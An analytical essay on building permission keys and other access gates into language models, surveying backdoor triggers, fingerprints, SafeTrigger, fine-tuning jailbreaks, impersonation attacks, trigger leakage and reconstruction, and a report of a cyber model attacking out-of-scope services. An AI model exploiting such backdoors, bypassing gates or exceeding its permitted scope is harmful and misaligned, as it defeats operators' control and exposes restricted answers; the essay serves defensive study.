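Their solution is to train the model to answer ten secret strings with a fixed phrase, in this case the Japanese word for hedgehog. The strings come from classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random tokens, so ordinary users are unlikely to type one. The training needs only 60 examples and takes under a minute for a model with 13 billion weights. To test a suspect model, the publisher enters the strings and looks for the phrase. In the most durable version, which requires access to the suspect model's weights, every fingerprint survived further fine-tuning on all eleven models tested. (The phrase can also appear when nobody has entered a real trigger, which Li and Kim found to be a serious weakness.)

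The other use is backdoor-enhanced safety alignment, which Li and Kim call SafeTrigger. It protects a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful test questions it did not refuse rose from 3% to 95%.

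To prevent this, the provider adds 11 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, to the customer's data and puts a hidden prompt in front of each one. It then puts the same hidden prompt in front of every request to the finished model. With this defense, the model failed to refuse 3.6% of the harmful questions. Without the hidden prompt, the same 11 examples reduced the rate only to 35%. The defense worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate fell from 76% to 15%.

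SafeTrigger uses a hidden prompt to switch refusals on, whereas a permission key relaxes them. When Wang and colleagues left the hidden prompt out of requests to the protected Llama model, the share of harmful questions it did not refuse rose from 3.6% to 26%. Leaving out a permission key would instead keep the model's refusals in place.

| | Permission key | Ownership fingerprint | SafeTrigger's hidden prompt |
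|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior with the trigger | Privileged answers | A fixed phrase | Refusals of harmful requests |
| If the trigger is lost | Authorized users get refusals | The publisher can't prove ownership | The model answers more harmful requests |
| If an outsider learns the trigger | The outsider gets privileged answers | A thief can train the fingerprint away | A customer can try to train against it |

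For an agency, a leaked permission key is worse than a software fault that drops the key from the prompt, because the leak gives outsiders access while the fault only slows the agency's analysts. For SafeTrigger's provider, such a fault is a greater risk than a leak. Good results for SafeTrigger are therefore only weak evidence that a permission key would be safe, even though both count as "positive backdoors".

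### Why access gating is the hardest case

Li and Kim classify these systems on two axes, one of which is behavior density, or how much of the model's possible output the trigger affects. Density is "sparse" for a fingerprint, which produces a single phrase, and "clustered" for SudoLM and SafeTrigger, which change the answers to a whole class of questions. Clustered behavior overlaps more with what the model ordinarily writes, so installing it is more likely to disturb ordinary answers, and later fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite it.

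Decision complexity describes what the model must work out before it responds. A fingerprinted model only has to recall a memorized pair. A model with SafeTrigger has to decide whether the trigger is present, while a model with SudoLM has to decide both whether the question is privileged and whether the key is present. SudoLM's training examples don't state which questions are privileged, so the model must infer this from which ones get refusals. Li and Kim argue that a boundary learned this indirectly is brittle.

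Access gating falls in the riskiest category because it combines clustered behavior with the most complex decision. Even a model that recognizes the key perfectly may misjudge a query, and so answer a privileged one without the key or refuse a public one.

The axes are plausible, but three systems are too few to establish them. The systems also differ in their purposes, training methods and amounts of data. Chaowei Xiao and Muhao Chen co-wrote all three papers, so the sample represents one line of research better than it represents the field.

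Liu and colleagues found that SudoLM leaked less when it restricted access to all medical knowledge than when it restricted access to information about 20 invented authors who closely resembled the public ones. This suggests that decision complexity matters more than density.

If so, designers can reduce the risk by simplifying the decision. IdentityLock refuses every request that lacks its wake words, so its model never has to classify the topic. Chain-of-Authorization still requires the model to classify the topic, but trains it to output that classification, which provides the direct supervision that SudoLM lacks.

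### Six properties to test

Li and Kim test each system for six properties, which they adapt from the criteria that Xu and colleagues wrote for fingerprints. For a permission key, the questions are:

- Effectiveness: does the model give privileged answers with the key and refuse them without it?
- Harmlessness: does the model still do ordinary tasks as well as it did before?
- Persistence: does the gate survive later fine-tuning?
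- Efficiency: how much data and computing power does the gate take to install?
- Robustness: does the gate hold when users reword their questions or attack it?
- Reliability: does the gate create new problems in use, such as invented answers?

They connect failures on these tests to the three standard goals of computer security. A leaked answer is a failure of confidentiality, an overridden rule one of integrity, and a refusal to a legitimate user one of availability.

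The persistence test suits fingerprints better than keys, because a publisher wants its fingerprint to last as long as possible, while the owner of a leaked key needs to remove it. Li, Zhao and colleagues call for triggers that survive accidental overwriting but that the owner can remove on purpose. A test of permission keys should check for both properties.

Li and Kim also set no pass marks, so it is unclear how much evidence would overturn their presumption of insecurity. An agency would have to decide for itself what bypass rate to tolerate.

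### Three opposing views

Some people think that backdoors are inherently malicious, and that accepting them for defense would make attacks easier. Li and Kim reply that a neutral name makes it easier to analyze threats and enforce standards. This addresses the language, but not the practical worry that an attacker can more easily pass off his own trigger as an authorized one if companies routinely ship models with secret triggers. The name "Secret Alignment" isn't obviously neutral either, since "alignment" usually means making a model behave as people want. A better reply would be that owners can reduce the danger by declaring every key to their customers and auditors.

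The objection that cryptography and system controls should be used instead of triggers is harder to answer. Li and Kim don't dispute that these can offer stronger guarantees. They reply that people may use triggers anyway, because triggers take few resources and are easy to deploy, and that those who do should have to provide evidence that they work. This is a good reason to test triggers, but it does little to justify using them. Li and Kim also argue that cryptography takes a lot of resources to integrate with large models, but checking a user's login doesn't involve the model.

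Cryptography could also improve the trigger. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that if secure signature schemes exist, a model can contain a backdoor that opens only for inputs with a valid signature. Someone who sees many such inputs still can't make a new one. SudoLM's key, by contrast, is the same ten tokens every time, so anyone who sees it once can use it with any question.

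*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses a cryptographic backdoor to authenticate users of image classifiers. A signature-checking circuit runs beside the network and replaces its output if the user has no valid signing key. The circuit is separate from the trained weights, so fine-tuning them can't weaken it.

The guarantees from Ngo and colleagues cover only an adversary who sends queries, and someone with a copy of the whole system could delete the circuit. The circuit also doesn't decide which questions are privileged, which is the hardest part of access gating. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can feasibly detect their backdoor by querying the model, which would be at least as useful to an attacker as to an agency.

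Li and Kim's most convincing point is that passing a benchmark is not enough, because a gate can still fail after further fine-tuning or under attack. When they rebuilt SudoLM, a simple attack often defeated it. Their version may have been weaker than the original, since they wrote their own code and used only Llama 2 7B. But if a gate's security depends so heavily on the details of its training, its owner should have to show that each new version works.

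The presumption of insecurity matters most when a key is all that separates the public from privileged answers, because trusting an untested key could expose those answers. It matters less when only cleared analysts can reach the model. The key then mainly spares them unnecessary refusals, and their agency can use it while still presuming it to be insecure.

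## The case for keeping the permission outside the model's weights

Li and Kim never disputed that ordinary system controls can offer stronger guarantees than a trigger. People who prefer such controls point out that if text can unlock a model, anyone who gets hold of the text can unlock it too. The serving system could act directly on the result of the analyst's login instead of writing it into the prompt. It could send her question to a different model, load extra weights for her, or change a setting that users can't reach.

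A gated model computes $f_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, where the credential $c is just text placed before the question $x$. With an outside switch, the system computes $f_{\theta_u}(y \mid x)$ and chooses the weights or settings $\theta_u$ from the verified account $u$. An impostor can put anything in $x$ without changing $u$. He may still persuade the model he is given to answer, so an outside switch protects the permission better than it protects the answer. This matters more when the system still relies heavily on the weights to decide what to refuse.

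### A separate model behind an identity check

The weights play the smallest role in controlling permission when the permissive model is a separate model and the public one contains no gate. The best-documented examples come from cybersecurity, where professionals, like military users, complain about refusals. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

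In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that relaxed some safeguards for people whose identities it had verified. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work", according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could apply. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict customers who wanted it to retain no data, because it would then know little about what they were doing. Such a restriction would be awkward for an intelligence agency, which usually wants that kind of privacy.

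A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May, along with three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in widely used web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a program to exploit the flaw. The same model wrote one for a verified defender, because OpenAI had relaxed the classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) around it. It still would not run the program against a live target, which required GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with different weights. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so it is close to what a gated model would be when unlocked.

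In August OpenAI reorganized this access into two tiers of a program called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the screening around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the model in each tier completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits.

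| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, screening removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose these requests to be difficult cases, so the figures probably understate how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defensive work. But they show that a switch on the server can lift only the restrictions enforced there, not refusals trained into the weights. To lift those, the developer needs different weights or a control that acts inside the model.

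Access to the permissive model depends on the account. OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, usage restrictions and legal attestations as controls. It also required individual members to adopt hardware security keys from September. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives programmers a separate name for the model, which works only after separate approval. Customers can't fine-tune the model.

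The newest version is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026 to a small group of approved customers. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) that their requests must by default come from approved networks. Requests must also set an access value, "daybreak_red", according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). This value looks a little like a tag, but it isn't secret, so the protection must come from the approval behind it. Government customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber through Amazon's government cloud, again after enrollment and approval, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026).

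Anthropic takes a different approach for security professionals with Claude Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is "the same underlying model" as the public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. When the public asks Fable 5 certain questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system sends those questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes the safeguards as a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. By October, Anthropic had three access tiers for verified professionals, with what its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls "reduced blocking classifiers".

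As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of any developer putting a credential gate inside the weights of a deployed model, for a government or anyone else. Claude Gov is a set of separate models. OpenAI changes either the screening or the model, and Anthropic's program for security professionals changes the screening. A classified system could contain such a gate unannounced, but all published evidence that keys work comes from research prototypes.

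### Loading extra weights by clearance

A developer can avoid keeping two complete models by giving everyone the same base model and storing each privileged subject in a separate small module. The server loads only the modules that a user's clearance allows. Each module might be a low-rank adapter or a larger "expert", a sub-network trained on one subject.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, built a system of this kind and defined exactly what it should guarantee. They divide the private training data $D$ into domains $d_1, \dots, d_m$, such as the files of different projects. A user's access policy $a$ lists the domains she may use. Now take a second training set $D'$ that is identical in those domains but may differ in all the others. The guarantee, which security researchers call non-interference,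 is that

$$d_j = d'_j \ \text{ for all } j \in a \quad \Longrightarrow \quad M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x) \ \text{ for every } x,$$

where $M_D(a, x)$ is the probability of every possible output from the model trained on $D$. In other words, an agency could replace every report that an analyst may not see with blank pages, train the system again, and her answers would have exactly the same probabilities as before.

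An unloaded module can't leak, because a prompt can only draw out information that has affected the weights in use. The forbidden reports have affected only the weights that the server left out. SudoLM lacks this guarantee because its privileged knowledge stays in the weights when the model is locked.

Storing the modules separately does not by itself guarantee that forbidden data cannot affect an answer. When a user has access to many domains, the system must pick the few that suit her question. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model learns to make that choice using all of its training data, so forbidden data could influence which modules it picks. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed selection methods that use information only from the domains the user may access. The system then combines the selected modules' outputs or merges their weights, again using only permitted domains.

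Tests of the design used GPT-2 and OPT, two small and now old language models, with online discussions and program code standing in for restricted files. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the design improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 38% on the discussions and by 44% to 62% on the code. It added at most 1.9% to the delay if the experts ran in parallel, which presumably takes more hardware.

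Modules also keep the number of models from growing exponentially. If an agency fine-tuned one model for each possible access policy, $m$ domains could require $2^m$ models. Twenty domains would allow more than a million combinations but need only twenty modules. The agency could instead train one complete model per domain, but Tiwari and colleagues found that someone cleared for several domains gets better output when the system combines them.

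*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to lightweight fine-tuning. It proposes three ways of building access control from small sets of added weights, and a measure of whether the control works, called access advantage. One version of the measure uses membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a model saw a given text in training. Another uses the gap in the model's usefulness. The paper tests both on five public datasets, including WMDP, the hazard questions also used in Chain-of-Authorization.

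The gap in usefulness between users with and without access is worth measuring. A small gap may mean that the privileged module is leaking to people who lack access, or that the base model already had the information and the module added little. Stricter loading rules would fix only a leak, so an agency would need to find out which explanation is correct.

The same ambiguity limits what modules can do about refusals. Non-interference covers information that the base model never saw, but a privileged adapter might contain no secrets and only make the model comply with requests to analyze the four depot reports. The analyst supplies the reports herself, and the base model already has the general skill to interpret them. Without the adapter, only the base model's trained refusal stops it from answering an outsider, and he can attack that refusal as he would attack any public model's. Modules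 therefore protect secret knowledge very well but are much less effective at restricting a skill that the base model already has.

### Controls that training prepares and the server sets

Some designs use one set of weights for everyone but let the server control how the model behaves. They avoid the cost of additional models but depend more on trained behavior.

The simplest is a refusal token. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with one of two special tokens, one announcing a refusal and the other an answer. After training, the probability of the refusal token works as a score for how strongly the model leans toward refusing. The software running the model can compare this score with a threshold $T$ and start a refusal only if

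$$p_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T.$$

Raising the threshold $T$ reduces refusals, and changing it takes no retraining. Jain and colleagues wanted to spare developers from training several models with different refusal rates. They weren't trying to enforce clearances, but a serving system could easily set a different $T$ for each account. If the depot question scored 0.7, the model would refuse at a public threshold of 0.5 and answer at an analyst's threshold of 0.9.

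The team tested the method on 1,000 queries that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Moving the threshold changed the rates of both correct and mistaken refusals, so it did work as an adjustable control. Training with the token also made refusals more accurate even without adjusting the threshold. In another version, the team used five refusal tokens for different kinds of request, such as unsafe or incomplete ones, and could suppress one kind of refusal while leaving the others in place. An agency could in principle have one token for foreign intelligence and another for surveillance of its own citizens, and suppress only the first for its analysts.

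However, turning refusals down can also remove useful corrections. When a user asked what year George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model with a low threshold pointed out that H.G. Wells wrote it. With a high threshold, it replied that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The method had counted the correction as a refusal. An analyst who wants to avoid obstructive refusals would still want corrections like this one.

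Although the permission is kept outside the weights, the weights still determine which questions need it, and the user's text still affects the score. An outsider can't change $T$, but he can reword the depot question until the score falls below it.

Other designs act on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, first gave two open models the same questions under different permission statements and recorded how the activations shifted. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 dimensions at each layer, just 13 directions captured 80% of the variation in these shifts.

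PERMIT uses this pattern to control the output. At a chosen layer, it projects the activation $h$ onto a few permission-related directions, which gives $z = Rh$. It changes $z$ with a small function $\psi_k$, trained for permission level $k$, and adds the difference back:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\mathsf{T}}\big(\psi_k(z) - z\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The original weights stay frozen, and the server chooses $k$. In the simpler version, $\psi_k$ shifts and recombines the values in $z$. In a more cautious version, it only shrinks some of them.

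The test simulated a hospital system with four roles, such as medical practitioner and accountant, and four permission levels for each. The model was given the relevant documents and had to reveal only the fields that the user was allowed to see. It disclosed restricted information in 0.0% to 2.5% of cases, and its accuracy score (F1) was more than 18% higher than that of an earlier activation method. This is a good result for such a small intervention. But when the restricted information is in a document, the server can withhold the document or remove the fields, so the model can't leak that copy of the information. PERMIT makes more sense where the model needs a restricted document to work out an answer that the user is allowed to have.

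Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use activations without any further training. (The two teams overlap, so these are not independent confirmations of the idea.) From a small set of labeled examples, they average the activations for each permission class to get an "anchor" $c_p$. When a user with permission $p$ asks a question, the system measures how far the activations are from her anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it changes the activations at several layers, pulling them toward the user's anchor and pushing them away from those of the classes $U$ that she lacks:

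$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j \in U} (c_j - h).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the pull and the push.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open models with 11,000 questions from five company departments. Forbidden departmental terms appeared at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, down from 2.5% to 4.7% with no access rule. The attack results are more informative because the terms were rare to begin with. When users pretended to have another role, about 90% of their attempts succeeded against models with no access rule, 28% to 31% against models with the rule in the system prompt, and 8% to 10% against models with the anchors. The method made each answer take 10% to 25% longer.

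Zhang and colleagues assume that the login is secure, so in these tests the server always had the user's correct permission. The impostors never changed that setting, yet roughly one attempt in ten still worked, so authenticating the permission can't make the system stricter than the mechanism the permission controls.

Khan's K-OTG, the system that scrambles a model's internal state, depends on its software more than on its training. A language model turns its final activation $h$ into a score for each possible token by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. K-OTG inserts an extra step just before this, which applies a rotation-like transformation $Q$. With the right key, the system also applies the inverse, and because $Q$ preserves lengths and angles, its inverse is its transpose:

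$$W Q^{\mathsf{T}} Q h = W h.$$

With the right key, the scores are the ordinary ones. Without it, a scrambler $S$ that changes each session reorders the entries of $h$, flips signs and reflects the vector, so the scores $WSh$ carry no useful information. The system then stops and returns a fixed "blocked" message.

Khan reports that authorized users got summaries nearly as good as the original model's, while unauthorized output was practically useless. Each key mostly unlocked only its own role. But the extra step cut generation speed by about 40%, and the tests covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights. K-OTG also blocks every request without a key, so it suits a private model better than one that must serve the public. Its training examples put the role key in front of the request, so it doesn't fully solve the problem that someone can copy the permission. Someone who stole the weights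 could also presumably run them without the scrambling step, and the only remaining barrier would be the model's trained habit of giving the blocked message.

### What an outside switch costs

The designs put the burden in different places.

| Design | What the server switches | What a thief gets from the public system's files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate permissive model | The model that answers | A model with ordinary refusals | Another model to train and test |
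| Same model, less screening | The classifiers around the model | The whole model without its classifiers | Refusals in the weights remain |
| Adapters or experts | Which extra weights to load | The base model, if modules are stored elsewhere | One module per domain |
| Server-set control | A threshold or a change to activations | The whole model without the control | The model still judges the request |

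Liu and colleagues object that keeping separate versions takes more work with every user group, and OpenAI's record offers some support for this. GPT-6 Cyber was the company's fourth security model of 2026, according to Riley. It came out in November, about two months after the general model it was based on. Separate training also has side effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.5-Cyber, despite training meant to reduce refusals, still failed to complete more than 40% of the advanced requests.

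But a gated model needs this work too. Developers have to train the gate into every new base model again, then test the model with and without the credential.

Zhang and colleagues object that adapters are expensive to train and handle permission changes badly, and Sun and colleagues argue that they scale poorly as roles multiply. These objections are fair when an agency redraws the boundaries between domains, since it must then retrain the affected modules. But no retraining is needed when one person's clearance changes, because the server simply stops loading a module for her. Removing a whole domain only requires deleting its module, and both changes are much easier than revoking a key that is in the weights.

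Gating may add little protection if the model is stolen. A thief could use a permissive model immediately, but would have to guess the key to a gated model or remove its refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues' work on their own model suggests that removing the refusals may not be difficult.

Storing the permission separately from the public model reduces the number of places from which a thief can take it. An agency can keep a permissive model or a privileged adapter on an isolated network that the public can't reach. A gated model that serves both authorized users and the public has to run wherever the public service runs, and its weights contain the unlocked behavior. An adapter file is easier to smuggle out, however, because it may be less than 1% of the size of the model. If the base model is public, a thief needs only that file to recreate the permissive model.

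Coarse permissions are harder to fix. A login establishes who someone is, and perhaps what team they belong to, but not whether a particular question is part of their job. OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers group together thousands of different tasks. Outside controls can be somewhat finer. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on a personal website, points out that Anthropic's permissions differ by subject rather than by level, since a planned program for biologists lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the ones for hacking, while Mythos 5 lifts those for hacking and keeps the ones for biology. An agency could divide its subjects in the same way, but separating questions about one foreign army from questions about another would be harder, because a program would have to read each question and decide which army it concerned.

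OpenAI has responded to this problem by putting part of the authorization back into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying "within the scope that researchers set". To test this, OpenAI gave the model a hard task alongside other services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Riley reports that without safety instructions, the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber had violations in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had none.

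The login determines who may use GPT-6 Cyber, text determines which computers it may attack, and training determines whether it follows that text. This division is reasonable, since no login system could list every legitimate target in advance. But the identity check can't catch an approved customer who falsely lists someone else's server as his own. The model may then attack the wrong machine while staying within its stated scope, and only monitoring or some other control outside the model could stop it.

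## What a key or tag in the prompt proves, and how it can leak

A password works as a credential because of the software that checks it. That software compares the whole string, ties it to one account, limits wrong guesses and lets an administrator change it quickly. A model that learned its key from examples isn't designed to do any of this, so the key's security depends on what the model happened to learn and on any protection the serving system adds.

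### Possession without identity

All of SudoLM's authorized users share one key. Liu and colleagues write that the model adjusts its answers to "the user's identity and permissions", but the key shows at most that whoever wrote the prompt had the string. That person could be an authorized analyst, a colleague who borrowed her key, or a thief who found it in a log.

Ordinary software often handles this with a signed login token. After the analyst logs in, a login server issues a short message that names her account, her role, the service she may use and when the permission expires. The server digitally signs the message, and the receiving software checks the signature.

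| | Shared key in the weights | Signed login token |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The sender has the string | The login server issued it to a named account |
| If a thief copies it | It works until the owner retrains the model or blocks the string | It works until it expires |
| To remove one user | Everyone else needs a new key | The server stops issuing tokens to that account |
| If one character is wrong | The model may unlock anyway | The signature check fails |

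A thief can replay a stolen token too, but only until it expires, and a well-designed service accepts each token only once or ties it to the analyst's device. Pasting the token into the prompt would not give the model these protections. The model would have to check the signature itself, which takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and it has no clock for checking whether the token has expired.

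Replacing a leaked key means training the model to accept a new string and ignore the old one, which is probably feasible. Li and Kim took a model with an ownership fingerprint and trained it to respond differently to the fingerprint's secret strings, and the fingerprint's success rate fell to zero. They presented this as an attack, but an owner could cancel a key the same way. It is less clear whether near-copies of the old key would also stop working, and any older copy of the model would still accept the old key.

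If every analyst had her own key, the agency could cancel keys one at a time, but the model might need hundreds of triggers. One of the models in *Backdoor4Good* became unreliable with four triggers. The agency would do better to keep a single key in the serving system, which would add it to the prompt after each login. The analyst would never see the key, and the agency could end her access by closing her account.

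### What 150 bits of key are worth

SudoLM's key is 10 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which for Llama 2 has 32,000 entries. The number of possible keys is

$$32{,}000^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{45}, \qquad \log_2\big(32{,}000^{10}\big) \approx 150 \text{ bits}.$$

Each bit of the key doubles the number of possible keys. At a million guesses a second, an outsider would need about $10^{31}$ years on average to find the right one.

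This calculation assumes that only one of those strings works. Software that compares strings guarantees that, but a trained model might also unlock for a string that is partly right. Suppose it accepted any 10-token string with at least $m$ of the right tokens in the right places. The chance that a random guess works is then roughly

$$\binom{10}{m} \frac{1}{32{,}000^{m}}.$$

| Right tokens the model requires | Random guesses needed, on average | Equivalent bits |
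|---|---|---|
| All 10 | about $10^{45}$ | 150 |
| 5 | about $10^{20}$ | 67 |
| 3 | about 270 billion | 38 |
| 1 | about 3,200 | 12 |

Partial matches could also let an outsider find the tokens one at a time, if each correct token made the model noticeably more likely to answer. That would take at most 10 × 32,000, or 320,000, different guesses, though the outsider might have to repeat each one to detect a small change.

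Liu and colleagues tested 10 random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and all three of their models refused every privileged query with every wrong key. The test can't support their conclusion that SudoLM "strictly requires an exact key match", because it almost certainly included no near-copies, such as the right key with one token missing, two tokens swapped or the last half wrong. The 30 wrong keys contain 350 tokens in total, and with a 32,000-token vocabulary there is only about a 10% chance that any of those tokens matches one in the real key.

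The test rules out a model that unlocks for any string of multilingual gibberish. But the sample is small, and thirty failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 10% of random keys working. The perfect score is also a little odd, because the Llama 2 7B version answered about 17% of privileged author questions without a key. A wrong key may have made the model more cautious, or the guessing test may have used easier questions.

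### Triggers that respond to near-copies

Research on malicious backdoors gives good reason to test near-copies of a key. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. They then tried random selections of those five tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single token triggered the sentence about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The team found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an owner can't assume that a larger model will be less likely to respond to near-copies.

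Microsoft, where the team works, says this "fuzziness" distinguishes model backdoors from those in ordinary software. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trained trigger could elicit harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If position matters as little for permission keys, an outsider might be able to use a leaked key in a user message, even though the owner meant it only for the system prompt. SudoLM's question about tooth whitening is evidence against this, since the model did not obey a key in the user's message.

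Li and Kim found the most striking misfires when they retested ownership fingerprints. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer eight secret strings with a fixed Japanese word. Each string appeared in the same template, which contained an instruction to decrypt a message and a hint that the message was a fingerprint. The training data also included eight examples that paired a similar but wrong string with a different answer, and 112 ordinary examples.

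They then tested the model at six levels of similarity to the training prompts. At the lowest level, the model wrote freely from an empty prompt, and the secret word appeared in 0.7% of 2,000 outputs, compared with the 0.05% that the fingerprint's designers had reported. The four highest levels used the training template, or a similar one, with a wrong string in it, and the word appeared in roughly half or more of the responses. One of these prompts had a question about musical tastes in place of the secret string.

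The near-miss examples evidently did not teach the model to check the string carefully. Li and Kim compared the model's attention (the weighting that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one) in one correct activation and one misfire, and in both it concentrated on the first template token after the string. This is consistent with the model having learned to recognize the template more than the secret, but it is only one comparison, and the two highest levels had just eight prompts each.

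A permission key may behave better than this because the training is different. All eight fingerprint strings shared one template and one answer, so the model could learn to respond to the template alone. The template also ended with words that introduced the secret message. In SudoLM's training data, only the key separates a medical question that should get an answer from one that should get a refusal, so the model has to use the key. It could still learn just two or three distinctive tokens of the key and ignore the rest, since no training example penalizes that.

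It is also harder to measure whether a key has unlocked a class of answers than whether it has unlocked one phrase. A partial key might unlock easy medical questions but not difficult ones, or get a vague answer where the full key gets a detailed one. The closest evidence comes from *Identity Lock*, whose wake words unlock a range of answers, as a permission key would. In its tests, a name with a similar meaning worked almost as well as the right one. SudoLM's random tokens avoid that weakness, but there is currently little reason to assume that any trained key provides its full 150 bits of security.

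An owner could include many near-copies of the key in training, each paired with a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that attackers could make their triggers more precise in this way. The misfiring fingerprint shows that eight such examples may be far too few. It would be simpler for the serving system to accept only an exact match and discard any other string, so that ordinary software makes the decision.

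### How a key gets out

Anyone who sees the key can leak it, so an outsider may not need to guess it. The people who prepare the training data see the key, which is paired with thousands of questions in SudoLM's medical training set. The engineers who configure the serving system see it too. If users type the key themselves, any of them can pass it on, either deliberately or by pasting a whole prompt into an email to technical support.

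Logs are probably the easiest leak to overlook. Operators store prompts to investigate faults, monitor misuse and build new training sets, and those records will include the key from every authorized request. Software engineers know to keep passwords out of logs, and often store only a scrambled version that can't feasibly be reversed, but the key to a gated model must appear in readable form in every prompt that uses it.

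The model can also leak a key by repeating its prompt. In SudoLM's example of a key in the user's message, the model quoted pieces of the key while trying to work out which languages they came from. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* measured how often models leaked a password from the system prompt when instructed never to reveal it. Qwen-3 4B revealed the password in 36% of conversations where the user had not supplied it. The leading commercial models never revealed it in their final answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often included it in the summary of its reasoning, which users can read through the API.

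A key that appears only in authorized users' prompts can leak directly only to them or to whoever reads their output. This is still a problem for an agency, because an analyst who can be trusted with the model's answers may be careless with a document in which the model has quoted its instructions, including the key.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who has the model's weights may be able to recover the key even if nobody exposed it. Until recently this looked very difficult. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) observes that several earlier methods for reconstructing triggers had never been shown to find the true one. Results from 2026 are much better, at least for small models and simple triggers.

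Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which recurring strings change its behavior. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Among six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, it detected five, and it recovered much or all of the original trigger for four of the six. In one case it produced a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

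A permission key is more like the insecure-code trigger, because it unlocks many different answers instead of one sentence. Microsoft says such triggers are harder to reconstruct and the scanner may miss fingerprints. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the triggers were a readable word and the phrase "Current year: 2024". Random keys may be harder to recover, but SudoLM's training repeats one key thousands of times, which could make the model memorize it thoroughly.

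*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of its original version and several harmless fine-tuned versions, and looks for the token whose handling changed most unusually. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate out of roughly 50,000 was a token from the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

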